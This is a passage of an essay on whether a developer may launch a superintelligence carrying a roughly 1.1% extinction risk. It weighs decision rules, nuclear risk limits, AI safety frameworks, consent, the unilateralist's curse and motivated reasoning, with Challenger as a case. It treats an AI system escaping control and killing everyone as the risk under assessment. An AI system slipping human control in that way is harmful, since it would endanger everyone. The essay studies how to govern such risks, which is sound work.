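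Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive could replace maximin with the simpler rule of choosing whichever option has the lowest chance of extinction. On the figures above, she would refuse a launch at 1.1% because the baseline danger is only 0.3%. But baseline dangers accumulate. At 0.1% a year, they reach 1.1% after about eleven years, so launching today would be safer than never launching.

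Waiting is safer still if it makes the launch less dangerous. If safety work halves the launch risk every year, a three-year wait would cut the total risk to about 0.4%, including the baseline risk during those years. The danger of inaction is therefore a good argument against refusing forever, but a poor one against a useful delay.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) accepts some precaution. When the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm are uncertain, he recommends paying to keep the option of preventing it later. Waiting gives a developer this kind of option, but is worthwhile only if safety improves enough to make up for the deaths during the delay.

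In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also defends special precautions against the worst outcomes. Two of his reasons are that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. He also distinguishes risk, where we know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we don't. His principle is more sensible than a ban on everything that might go wrong, but it doesn't tell the developer how much precaution is enough.

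### Whose future counts

None of these rules specifies whether to count people who are not yet born. Under expected utility, if only people alive today count, a launch that gives them much longer lives could make *s* as high as 35. But if future people count too, and humanity would otherwise build a safer superintelligence within a few years and have thousands of years ahead of it, launching now would only bring the benefits forward slightly. In that case *s* might be about 1.001, while extinction would still lose everything.

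Counting only present people also weakens the case for maximin. For a patient who will die this week without the launch, the worst outcome is much the same either way. Taleb and colleagues' idea of ruin fits better with a concern for humanity's survival than with a concern only for present people, because everyone now alive will eventually die even if humanity survives.

| Rule | At a 1.1% risk | At a 20% risk | Baseline | Future generations |
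|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Launch if *s* > 1.011 | Launch if *s* > 1.25 | Safe in these figures, but its dangers can be added | Count only if included in the values |
| Buchak's rule, with *p*² | Launch if *s* > 1.022 | Launch if *s* > 1.56 | As for expected utility | As for expected utility |
| Cutoff at 1 in 10,000 | Launch if *s* > 1.011 | Launch if *s* > 1.25 | Dangers below the cutoff drop out | As for expected utility, except for tiny chances of affecting them |
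| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Must be free of any possible extinction | Extinction is clearly the worst outcome if they count |
| Taleb and colleagues' rule | Refuse | Refuse | Must not threaten comparable harm | Protected by avoiding ruin |
| Sunstein's catastrophe version | Take precautions, with no fixed limit | Take precautions, with no fixed limit | Its dangers count too | Distant benefits count |

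The choice between expected utility and Buchak's rule matters less here than the value of *s*. Both rules rule out the launch even at a 1.1% risk if *s* is 1.001, but permit it even at a 20% risk if *s* is 35.

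## Setting a limit on risk and deciding who may accept it

Expected utility and Buchak's rule both depend on *s*, the value of a successful launch, which nobody can estimate well. Regulators of dangerous industries avoid much of this problem by setting a tolerability limit, a probability of harm above which an activity normally may not go ahead, whatever its benefits. But it is unclear who has the right to set such a limit for eight billion people.

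### Britain's nuclear limits

After leading a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. The resulting guidelines, HSE (1988), sort risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended this approach to other industries, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

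The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses these bands. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) expresses them as a person's chance of dying in a given year because of activities on a nuclear site.

| Band | Member of the public | Worker | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | A new facility should not go ahead |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
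| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The same duty applies, but inspectors need not press for more |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits on risk to the public per plant-year, but ONR limits the risk to one person per year. Someone who lives beside three reactors on one site faces the risk from all three, and the limit applies to the total.

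Under the "reasonably practicable" test, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the disproportion must be greater where the risk is higher. Suppose a measure costs $15 million and is expected to save one life, valued at $10 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but an operator whose risk is near the upper limit might still have to adopt it.

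Most of the figures are guides for inspectors and have no legal force. ONR warns inspectors not to argue over refining a calculation until it just meets a target, because a slightly different estimate doesn't make an unsafe plant safe.

ONR has a separate limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more, counting later deaths from radiation. The chance of such an accident at a site should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times stricter than the limit for one member of the public.

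### The running case against these limits

If the whole 1.1% risk from the launch fell in one year, it would be about 110 times the upper limit for a member of the public. Even the developer's figure of 0.1% is ten times that limit and equals the limit for nuclear workers, who are trained and paid and can resign.

The limit for large accidents is more relevant, because the launch would kill everyone at once if it went wrong. That limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 100 people. A 1.1% risk is about 1,100 times higher, and the launch could kill 80 million times as many people. ONR has no limit for the death of everyone. If the permitted probability shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 8 trillion for 8 billion deaths. Nobody designed the limit to be extrapolated this way, but the result suggests that "110 times" understates the gap.

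However, the units don't match exactly, because ONR's limits are annual and apply to sites that run for decades, while the launch happens once. Someone who spent 80 years beside a site at the upper limit would have about a 0.8% chance of dying because of it. The developer could therefore spread its 1.1% over 80 years, or about 0.014% a year, and claim to be only slightly above the limit.

ONR has considered such arguments and accepts that annual figures are poorly suited to short periods of high risk. Its draft revision of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) would not let an operator justify such a period only by averaging the risk over a longer time. The operator would also have to consider how to reverse the situation or regain control if something went wrong. The developer in the running case could not meet that condition, because nobody can recall the system once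 it is running.

American aviation instead measures risk per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. An aircraft exactly at that limit would have to fly continuously for about 1,200 years to reach a 1.1% risk of such a failure.

A defender of the launch could reply that a superintelligence might cure ageing, while a power station only makes electricity, which other stations can also make. A fixed limit does ignore unusually large benefits, which is a serious weakness if Bostrom is right about how long people could live. But the public limit protects people who have not agreed to the risk.

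Limits like these are also political judgements, and Britain is reconsidering how it applies them. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the report of a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, criticised an overly conservative culture and said that the government, not individual regulators, must define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government accepted all the recommendations in principle. In March 2026 it promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). Even if Britain raised its limit on risk to the public a hundredfold, a 1.1% risk in one year would still exceed it.

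### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

AI companies write documents called safety frameworks to explain how they will manage severe risks. These rarely set a limit on the probability of harm. Most rely on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold in testing, the company says it will tighten security, restrict access or stop.

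AI companies have a reason for not estimating risk the way the nuclear industry does. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a serious accident by breaking it into smaller events. Engineers worked backwards from a damaged reactor core to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it, and forwards from each fault to its possible results, then gave each event a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that this method works only if engineers can identify most failures in advance. That is hard for general-purpose AI, because it operates in open-ended settings, nobody can fully follow how it reaches its decisions, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

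Capability is easier to measure than risk, because a developer can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. But capability is only part of risk. If laboratory equipment became cheaper, a model that could help design a virus would become more dangerous without scoring any higher on its tests. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capability thresholds mainly show whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions that affect how likely it is.

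They also find that frameworks usually judge each risk separately without adding them up. A company might accept five 0.3% risks without noticing that together they come to about 1.5%. Companies also often leave no safety margin in case their tests understate what a model can do, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for one.

Capability thresholds are of little help in the running example. A superintelligence would cross all of them, and the developer would then have to rely on its safety argument to show that its safeguards were good enough. The developer would still need a risk limit to judge whether a remaining risk of 1.1% was too high.

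*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set such limits. It quotes the US standards agency NIST, which says that where catastrophic risks are present, development should cease "until risks can be sufficiently managed". Unless the limit is stated as a number, or at least described clearly, each company can decide for itself what "sufficiently" means.

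### How the frameworks scored

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more then checked all the results for consistency.

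Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No framework reached 25% on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. The table gives the three highest scores and, for comparison, Google DeepMind's.

| Company | Overall score | Score on risk tolerance | How its framework describes intolerable harm |
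|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 22% | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks, with nothing for loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% | A "heightened risk of severe harm", which it does not define |

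None of the twelve companies gave a probability for the harm it described. xAI and ONR both use a figure of 100 deaths, but ONR also states the highest probability of such an accident that it will normally tolerate. Without that probability, nobody can tell whether xAI would accept a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths or only a 1 in 100,000 chance. No company explained how it chose its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice on it.

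Commitments to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate were also weak. Four companies shared the top score of 50%. One of them, xAI, says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careless company could outscore a careful one by writing a more precise document. A framework could also score well for a clear threshold that was dangerously high. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, and one of them was lead author on the proposal that supplied their criteria. They also scored a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. But any reader of the twelve documents can check the lack of stated probabilities without relying on the scores.

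### Marginal risk

Some frameworks judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what would exist without it. This is sensible in some cases. For example, a chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe adds little danger if anyone can find the recipe in a library. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

The result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers use different ones: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Comparison with competitors is the easiest to abuse, because each dangerous release makes the next one look more acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found clauses allowing this comparison in the frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Anthropic's framework, the company "might decide to lower the Required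 Safeguards" if another company had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards.

Suppose two companies each promise that a new system will be at most 0.1 percentage points riskier than the other's latest. The first launches a system with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the second launches one at 0.2%. If they continue this way, the eleventh system will have a risk of 1.1%, though neither company has broken its promise. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing.

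Judging a system by its marginal risk also makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already use one company's model gains little from a second model with the same abilities. But if two superintelligent systems each have an independent 1.1% chance of killing everyone, launching both raises the overall chance to about 2.2%. The second developer adds almost as much danger as the first, so it can't excuse its launch by pointing out that a similar system already exists.

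### When may someone impose a risk on others?

The Federal Aviation Administration, a public agency, limits how often aircraft makers' planes may crash, whereas AI companies mostly set their own limits on risk. In Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, the writer Sam Harris imagines ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to switch on a superintelligence. He asks whether any single company should be able to decide humanity's fate, and thinks the question "nearly answers itself". He also finds the idea of never building such a machine almost as frightening as building one.

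The obvious principle, that nobody may endanger other people without their consent, would make ordinary life impossible. Drivers endanger pedestrians and can't ask permission from everyone they pass. Someone with an unnoticed cold might infect a friend by visiting her.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to keep the principle without forbidding ordinary activities. He starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but accepts exposing someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test, because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and many of them also drive. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he adds that people should have as much influence over the risks they face as possible without losing the benefits.

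The developer in the running case would have trouble meeting these conditions. A farmer in Malawi would share the danger equally with the company's owners, but she has no guarantee of an equal share of the medicine or wealth and no influence over the launch. The developer could improve its case by giving everyone a legal claim to the benefits and letting a public body decide whether to launch. These steps would make the risk less unfair, though they wouldn't make the system less likely to kill her.

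Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a small convenience for millions can't outweigh one person's death. They disagree about how to apply this to risks. Some, such as Johann Frick, take an *ex ante* view, on which a person's objection weakens as the harm to her becomes less likely. On the *ex post* view, the objection belongs to whoever is eventually harmed, and its strength doesn't depend on how likely the harm was.

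Aviation shows how the two views differ. Planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground. On the *ex post* view, such a death seems to outweigh any passenger's interest in a faster journey, which would rule out most flying. On the *ex ante* view, nobody has a strong objection, because each person's risk from falling planes is tiny and nearly everyone gains something from air travel.

The *ex ante* view may even favour an immediate launch. An elderly patient could lose far more from a year's delay than a healthy 20-year-old would lose from launching now, so the patient might have the stronger objection.

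But contractualists judge general principles. A principle that let this developer gamble with everyone's lives because it thought the odds were good would let careless companies do the same. The elderly patient has reason to reject that principle, even if she would like this developer to go ahead. She could reasonably prefer one that required approval from a body representing the people at risk.

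Delay also raises a problem of consent, since nobody asks dying people whether they agree to wait. Many philosophers think killing someone is worse than failing to save her, so a launch needs permission more than a delay does. But a government that banned a working cure would still owe patients a justification.

Everyday risks are also much smaller. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, or roughly 1 in 6,700. The 87 million expected deaths in the running case equal more than seventy years of road deaths. Societies also keep changing their traffic laws after seeing what goes wrong, but extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake.

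### What the public has said

Nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, so the realistic substitute is some form of public approval. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

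The 64% includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban, so it is wrong to report that nearly two-thirds of Americans want superintelligence banned forever. The phrase "proven safe" also makes caution easy to endorse, because few people would ask for an unsafe machine. The survey didn't ask how much risk people would accept in return for a cure for cancer or a much longer life.

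In January 2025 YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group. About 60% supported a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% supported a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release. Both organisations that paid for these polls want tighter controls, which is a reason to read the wording carefully. Both polls also predate the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which may have changed opinion. Still, neither result suggests that the public has accepted the risk.

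On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people later added their names.

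The statement treats safety and consent as separate conditions, so neither scientists nor voters could authorise a launch alone. But it gives no number for either condition. A "broad consensus" might mean 70% of researchers or 95%, and they might agree that a system was "safe" while accepting a 1 in 1,000 risk. The statement also does not specify whose approval would count. Americans are only about 4% of the people a launch would endanger, and a majority vote anywhere would still impose the risk on those who voted against it.

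### The unilateralist's curse

Public approval protects people only if developers need it. Suppose five developers can each launch a superintelligence, and a launch would in fact be unsafe. Each studies the evidence honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the launch safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

or 41%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision belongs to whoever is most optimistic. The curse needs no greed or carelessness, since ordinary errors of judgement are enough.

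| Developers | Chance of an unsafe launch if any one can act | Chance if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

Adding developers raises the chance of an unsafe launch if each can act alone, but lowers it if they have to vote. The figures assume that developers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. If all five relied on the same fallible test, they would all be right or all be wrong. The chance of an unsafe launch would be 10% under either rule, so voting would not reduce the risk. A vote is more useful if the voters use different evidence and methods.

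A developer can reduce the danger without a formal vote by treating the others' judgements as evidence. Suppose she begins with even odds that a launch is safe, and that each developer has a 90% chance of judging correctly either way. She then finds that she alone of the five thinks it safe. For a safe launch, this requires one correct judgement and four mistakes, while for an unsafe launch it requires one mistake and four correct judgements. The odds that the launch is safe are therefore

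$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1^4}{0.1 \times 0.9^4} = \frac{1}{729}$$

Her own analysis may still look convincing to her, but she should trust it much less after learning that the other four disagree.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position lean towards doing what the group would do. They don't think one person should always be able to stop everyone else, because a veto has its own version of the curse, in which one person's mistake blocks a safe launch. If a launch really is safe, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it unsafe, requiring all five to agree would block it 41% of the time. People might die without the medicines the system would have helped develop. But the group could look at the evidence again the next year, and nobody could undo an unsafe launch.

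## Telling a justification from a rationalisation

The unilateralist's curse applies even when every developer judges the evidence honestly. But real developers have years of work and a lot of money at stake, and people who want a conclusion tend to be less critical of the evidence for it, usually without noticing, so a rationalisation can be sincere.

### Believing what one wants to believe

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The bias comes in when they search their memories for facts and rules that support it, unaware that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion.

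In her best-known experiment, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although men who drink a lot of coffee presumably start with much the same beliefs about it as women who do. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

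In a later experiment, some people read that caffeine made a disease worse and others read that it slowed the disease down. Heavy caffeine consumers tended to doubt the first claim, and light consumers the second. The doubters judged the research a little more harshly, listing fewer strengths and rating its methods as less sound, but they could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones.

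A randomised trial, *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information*, found that the people most at risk rated a health warning more highly after reflecting on something they valued about themselves. This reflection taught them nothing about caffeine, so the result counts against the explanation that heavy coffee drinkers rate such warnings lower because they know more about coffee. In experiments with more than 4,200 people, Exley and Kessler similarly found that those with a selfish motive made systematic errors, which shrank dramatically or disappeared when the researchers removed the motive.

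Even so, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats it as an open question how researchers can tell whether motivated reasoning or something else caused a biased judgement. If psychologists find this hard even with control groups, nobody should expect to identify an executive's motivated reasoning from a speech.

### Leaning before deciding

It is hard to keep an open mind until all the evidence is in. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) found that people who were given a reason to prefer one option at the start read new information as favouring it. People with no initial preference did the same once they began to lean towards one option. Both effects were larger than the better-known tendency to see a choice more favourably after making it.

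In two follow-up experiments reported in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, consumers compared two invented brands one feature at a time. The information didn't clearly favour either brand, but people interpreted each new feature as favouring whichever brand was already ahead in their minds, even when they didn't have to choose. This distortion was roughly twice as large as the one usually found after a decision. A small early lead can therefore grow, because the first ambiguous fact affects how people read the second.

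A launch decision involves judging one system rather than choosing between two brands. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) extended the research to judgements of this kind. The effect has also appeared in choices between gambles. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, whose third experiment had 223 participants, calls the effect "relatively stable and robust".

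Professional training helps only partly. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, auditors and salespeople both distorted information substantially, though auditors did so less. Salespeople choosing between two restaurants shifted their ratings by an average of 1.37 points on a nine-point scale. Holding people accountable for their decisions reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors. Newswise describes a similar bias in prospective jurors, who read trial evidence as supporting the side they currently favoured.

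Timing may partly explain the disappointing result for accountability. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A safety board that first questions a developer after the test results are in may be too late to improve the developer's thinking, though it can still reject the launch.

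### Liking the benefit and discounting the risk

The more beneficial people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is. This is surprising because the dangerous technologies that stay in use should mostly be useful ones, since people have little reason to accept danger without some benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that both judgements come from a single feeling of liking or disliking, which they called the affect heuristic.

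In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues put people under time pressure, so they had less time to analyse, and their tendency to judge risk as low when they judged benefit as high grew stronger. The second experiment gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that its benefits were high then judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. The correlation between the two judgements was −0.74, where −1 would mean they always moved in exactly opposite directions. The margin of error was wide, from −0.92 to −0.30.

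*Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendić et al., 2021) repeated the second experiment in two larger studies with a stricter analysis. It again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across three technologies, though one expected effect did not appear. The replication confirms that the two judgements are linked. It is weaker evidence that a feeling links them, because someone might also reason that a well-designed product is probably both useful and safe.

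In the running case, the developer's staff spend their days thinking about the diseases their system will cure. If the affect heuristic works on them as it did on the participants, those thoughts will lower their estimate of the chance that the system kills everyone, although a cure for cancer is no evidence that the system is under control. Someone who dreads the launch may make the opposite mistake and decide that the cures would do little good.

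### Excusing the harm

A person can also judge a risk accurately and still find a way to feel comfortable imposing it. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli et al., 1996) describes how people switch off the self-reproach that would normally stop them from doing harm. They connect the harmful act to a worthy purpose, spread the responsibility or pass it to someone else, play down the injury, or blame and belittle the victims.

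The developer in the running case could easily use any of these. It could talk about the patients it will save. It could point out that the board approved the launch and the regulator didn't object, or call the death of eight billion people a "tail risk". It could dismiss its critics as hysterical.

Bandura's team studied Italian schoolchildren and found that those who more readily accepted such excuses also behaved more aggressively. This is only a correlation, and it may not apply to company executives. Children who already hit others have a reason to adopt excuses, so the aggression probably accounts for some of the excuses. The excuses are more useful as a list of things to listen for than as proof of anyone's motive, because some are also good reasons, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open for a worthy purpose.

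### How managers think about risk

Most of these experiments involved students, consumers or children. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), by the organisation scholars James March and Zur Shapira, reviewed research on executives. March and Shapira concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability but pay close attention to performance targets. A company just behind a rival may therefore take a risk that it would refuse if it were comfortably ahead.

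Managers also distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. They believe they can use skill and information to improve their odds, while a gambler has to accept the odds as they are. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's description of Shapira's later book on the subject, executives also imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and the need to stay in control strongly influences them.

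Amodei's objection to picturing AI as dice makes much the same distinction. That distinction is sensible for most business decisions, because a manager whose new product sells badly can cut the price or withdraw it. The developer in the running case has that sort of control only until the launch. Managers who ignore probabilities may also miss the importance of correcting an estimate from 0.1% to 1.1%, since both sound small.

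Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers are also overoptimistic because they treat each problem as unique, basing forecasts on their own plans and neglecting how similar efforts turned out. A developer of superintelligence has a better excuse than most for doing this, since nobody has built it before. But the developer can still look up how often confident safety arguments have failed.

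### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

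The shuttle's record fits the engineers' estimate better. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions before retiring the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

But engineers also disagreed with each other. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. The people who had built the engines were more optimistic than engineers outside the company, but less so than the managers who had to defend the programme.

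Managers could point to 24 shuttle flights that had come home safely. That was weaker evidence than it looked, because even with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight, there would be a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row. On some of those flights, hot gas had also eroded the O-rings, which were not designed to erode. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam under an ordinary load, which shows that the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

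He found the same drift in the rules for the engines' turbine blades. NASA seems to have begun with a rule from civil aviation, which required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time being approved and counted a cracked blade as a failure. Then blades cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. It also argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the blades might have been safe. But NASA was changing the standard to fit the blades, so the standard was no longer a test of whether to fly.

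Feynman was unsure whether managers exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding or sincerely believed what they said. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argues that they were sincere and did not knowingly gamble with lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, engineers and managers investigated the first damaged O-rings, judged the damage acceptable and came to expect it. They then compared the next, slightly worse damage with that new standard. Vaughan called this gradual shift, which didn't require anyone to break a rule, the normalisation of deviance.

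Her critics think this lets the managers off too lightly. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that explaining the disaster by culture hides the role of power. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. At least one of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had not come to see the damage as normal. Six months earlier, he had warned in writing that the seals could cause a catastrophe.

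Vaughan's explanation fits the earlier flights better than the last one. It shows how NASA could keep approving a flawed design without anyone lying. On the night before the last launch, managers had the authority to ignore the engineers' specific warning. Uncertainty counted in favour of launching because, as Boisjoly told the commission, the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove it was safe.

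### What a bad motive proves

These findings may not apply to superintelligence, because most of the experiments involved low-stakes subjects, such as invented brands or an article about coffee. *Hot Cognition* (Thagard and Kunda, 1987) suggests that motivated inference requires strong motivation, which would make it more likely where a fortune or a life's work is at stake. But high stakes also give people a reason to be accurate, and a developer's own staff have about as strong a reason as anyone could, since they too would die in an extinction.

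Wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method and know that it is better. It did not cure several of the biases Kunda reviewed, and it made one worse. High stakes did not stop Challenger's managers from misjudging the risk, although their own lives were not in danger. Nobody has a proven method for estimating the probability of catastrophe from superintelligence, so even a developer that badly wants to be right has no reliable way to correct its own optimism.

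A bad motive also doesn't make an argument false. If a tobacco company finds an arithmetic error in a study of smoking, the error is real, and anyone who can check the arithmetic can ignore the company's motive. Motive matters when outsiders have to take someone's word, as they often must with an AI company that keeps its evidence secret.

Suppose outsiders think a launch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A neutral reviewer would approve 90% of safe launches and 10% of unsafe ones, so her approval should raise their confidence from 50% to 90%. The developer would approve 99% of safe launches but also 80% of unsafe ones. Its approval should raise their confidence to only

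$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.80} \approx 55\%$$

The approval is very weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger. If the same developer says its system is unsafe, outsiders should take the warning very seriously, because the developer would reject 20% of unsafe launches and only 1% of safe ones. They should then be about 95% sure that the launch is unsafe.

### Five tests

Outsiders have to infer people's reasons from what those people wrote and did. None of the following tests is conclusive, but the decision probably doesn't depend on a reason that fails several of them.

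**Did the reason come before the decision?** Dated documents can show whether a safety argument existed before the developer committed itself. The board's vote is usually too late a cutoff, because Russo's experiments suggest that people start distorting the evidence as soon as they favour one option. A better cutoff is when the developer raised the money or promised the product. A reason found later can still be good, but it can't explain the developer's choice.

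**Would the choice change if the reason were false?** This test comes closest to the definition of a justification. The best evidence is a case where the reason failed. CERN kept its verdict on its collider after several of the arguments for it had failed, whereas Kate Adamala gave up on making a mirror cell after studying the risks. The test can mislead when someone has two good reasons. A doctor who recommends an operation to treat both a tumour and a blocked artery would still recommend it if the artery turned out to be clear. It is therefore fairer to ask whether the choice would change if all the stated reasons failed together.

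**Did anyone examine the opposing case as hard?** The number of critics a company consulted doesn't show how fairly it weighed their arguments. In the three studies of *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people looked for a balanced mix of positive and negative information before choosing, but evaluated what they found in favour of the option they preferred. Kunda describes a similar result among supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Each group found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted its view, and the two groups disagreed more after reading the same mixed evidence.

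This sort of bias can corrupt a safety test without anyone faking a result. Suppose an unsafe system fails a test half the time. The developer accepts every pass, but after a failure looks for a fault in the test and runs it once more. The unsafe system will then pass 75% of the time. Developers can guard against this by agreeing on the test and the rule for repeating it before anyone sees a result. NASA's software division was a good model. A separate group tested each new program as a suspicious customer would, trying to break it. Feynman found no sign there of the slipping standards he saw in the boosters and engines, though he noted that managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

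**Did the speaker name a stopping point in advance?** The developer in the running case could promise in writing not to launch if an independent team put the risk above 0.2%. At the corrected figure of 1.1%, it would have to stop. But as with the turbine blades, a limit is not enough if the people it restrains can redefine failure, so the promise also has to specify how to measure the risk and who decides. Readers can check the record to see whether AI developers have kept promises of this kind. A developer may have an honest reason to change a limit, such as learning that its test was faulty. A change is more suspicious when the old limit was about to stop something that the new one allows.

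One way to tell a justification from a rationalisation is to ask whether the speaker would accept the same reason from a rival. Suppose a competitor launched its system and published the developer's safety argument with only the company's name changed. If the developer would call that launch reckless, it has to identify a relevant difference between the companies, such as a better record of catching faults. Saying "We are more careful" isn't enough, because the competitor would say the same. The claim that someone worse will otherwise build superintelligence is especially hard to defend under this test, since every developer can make it about the others.

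### Testing those who call for a halt

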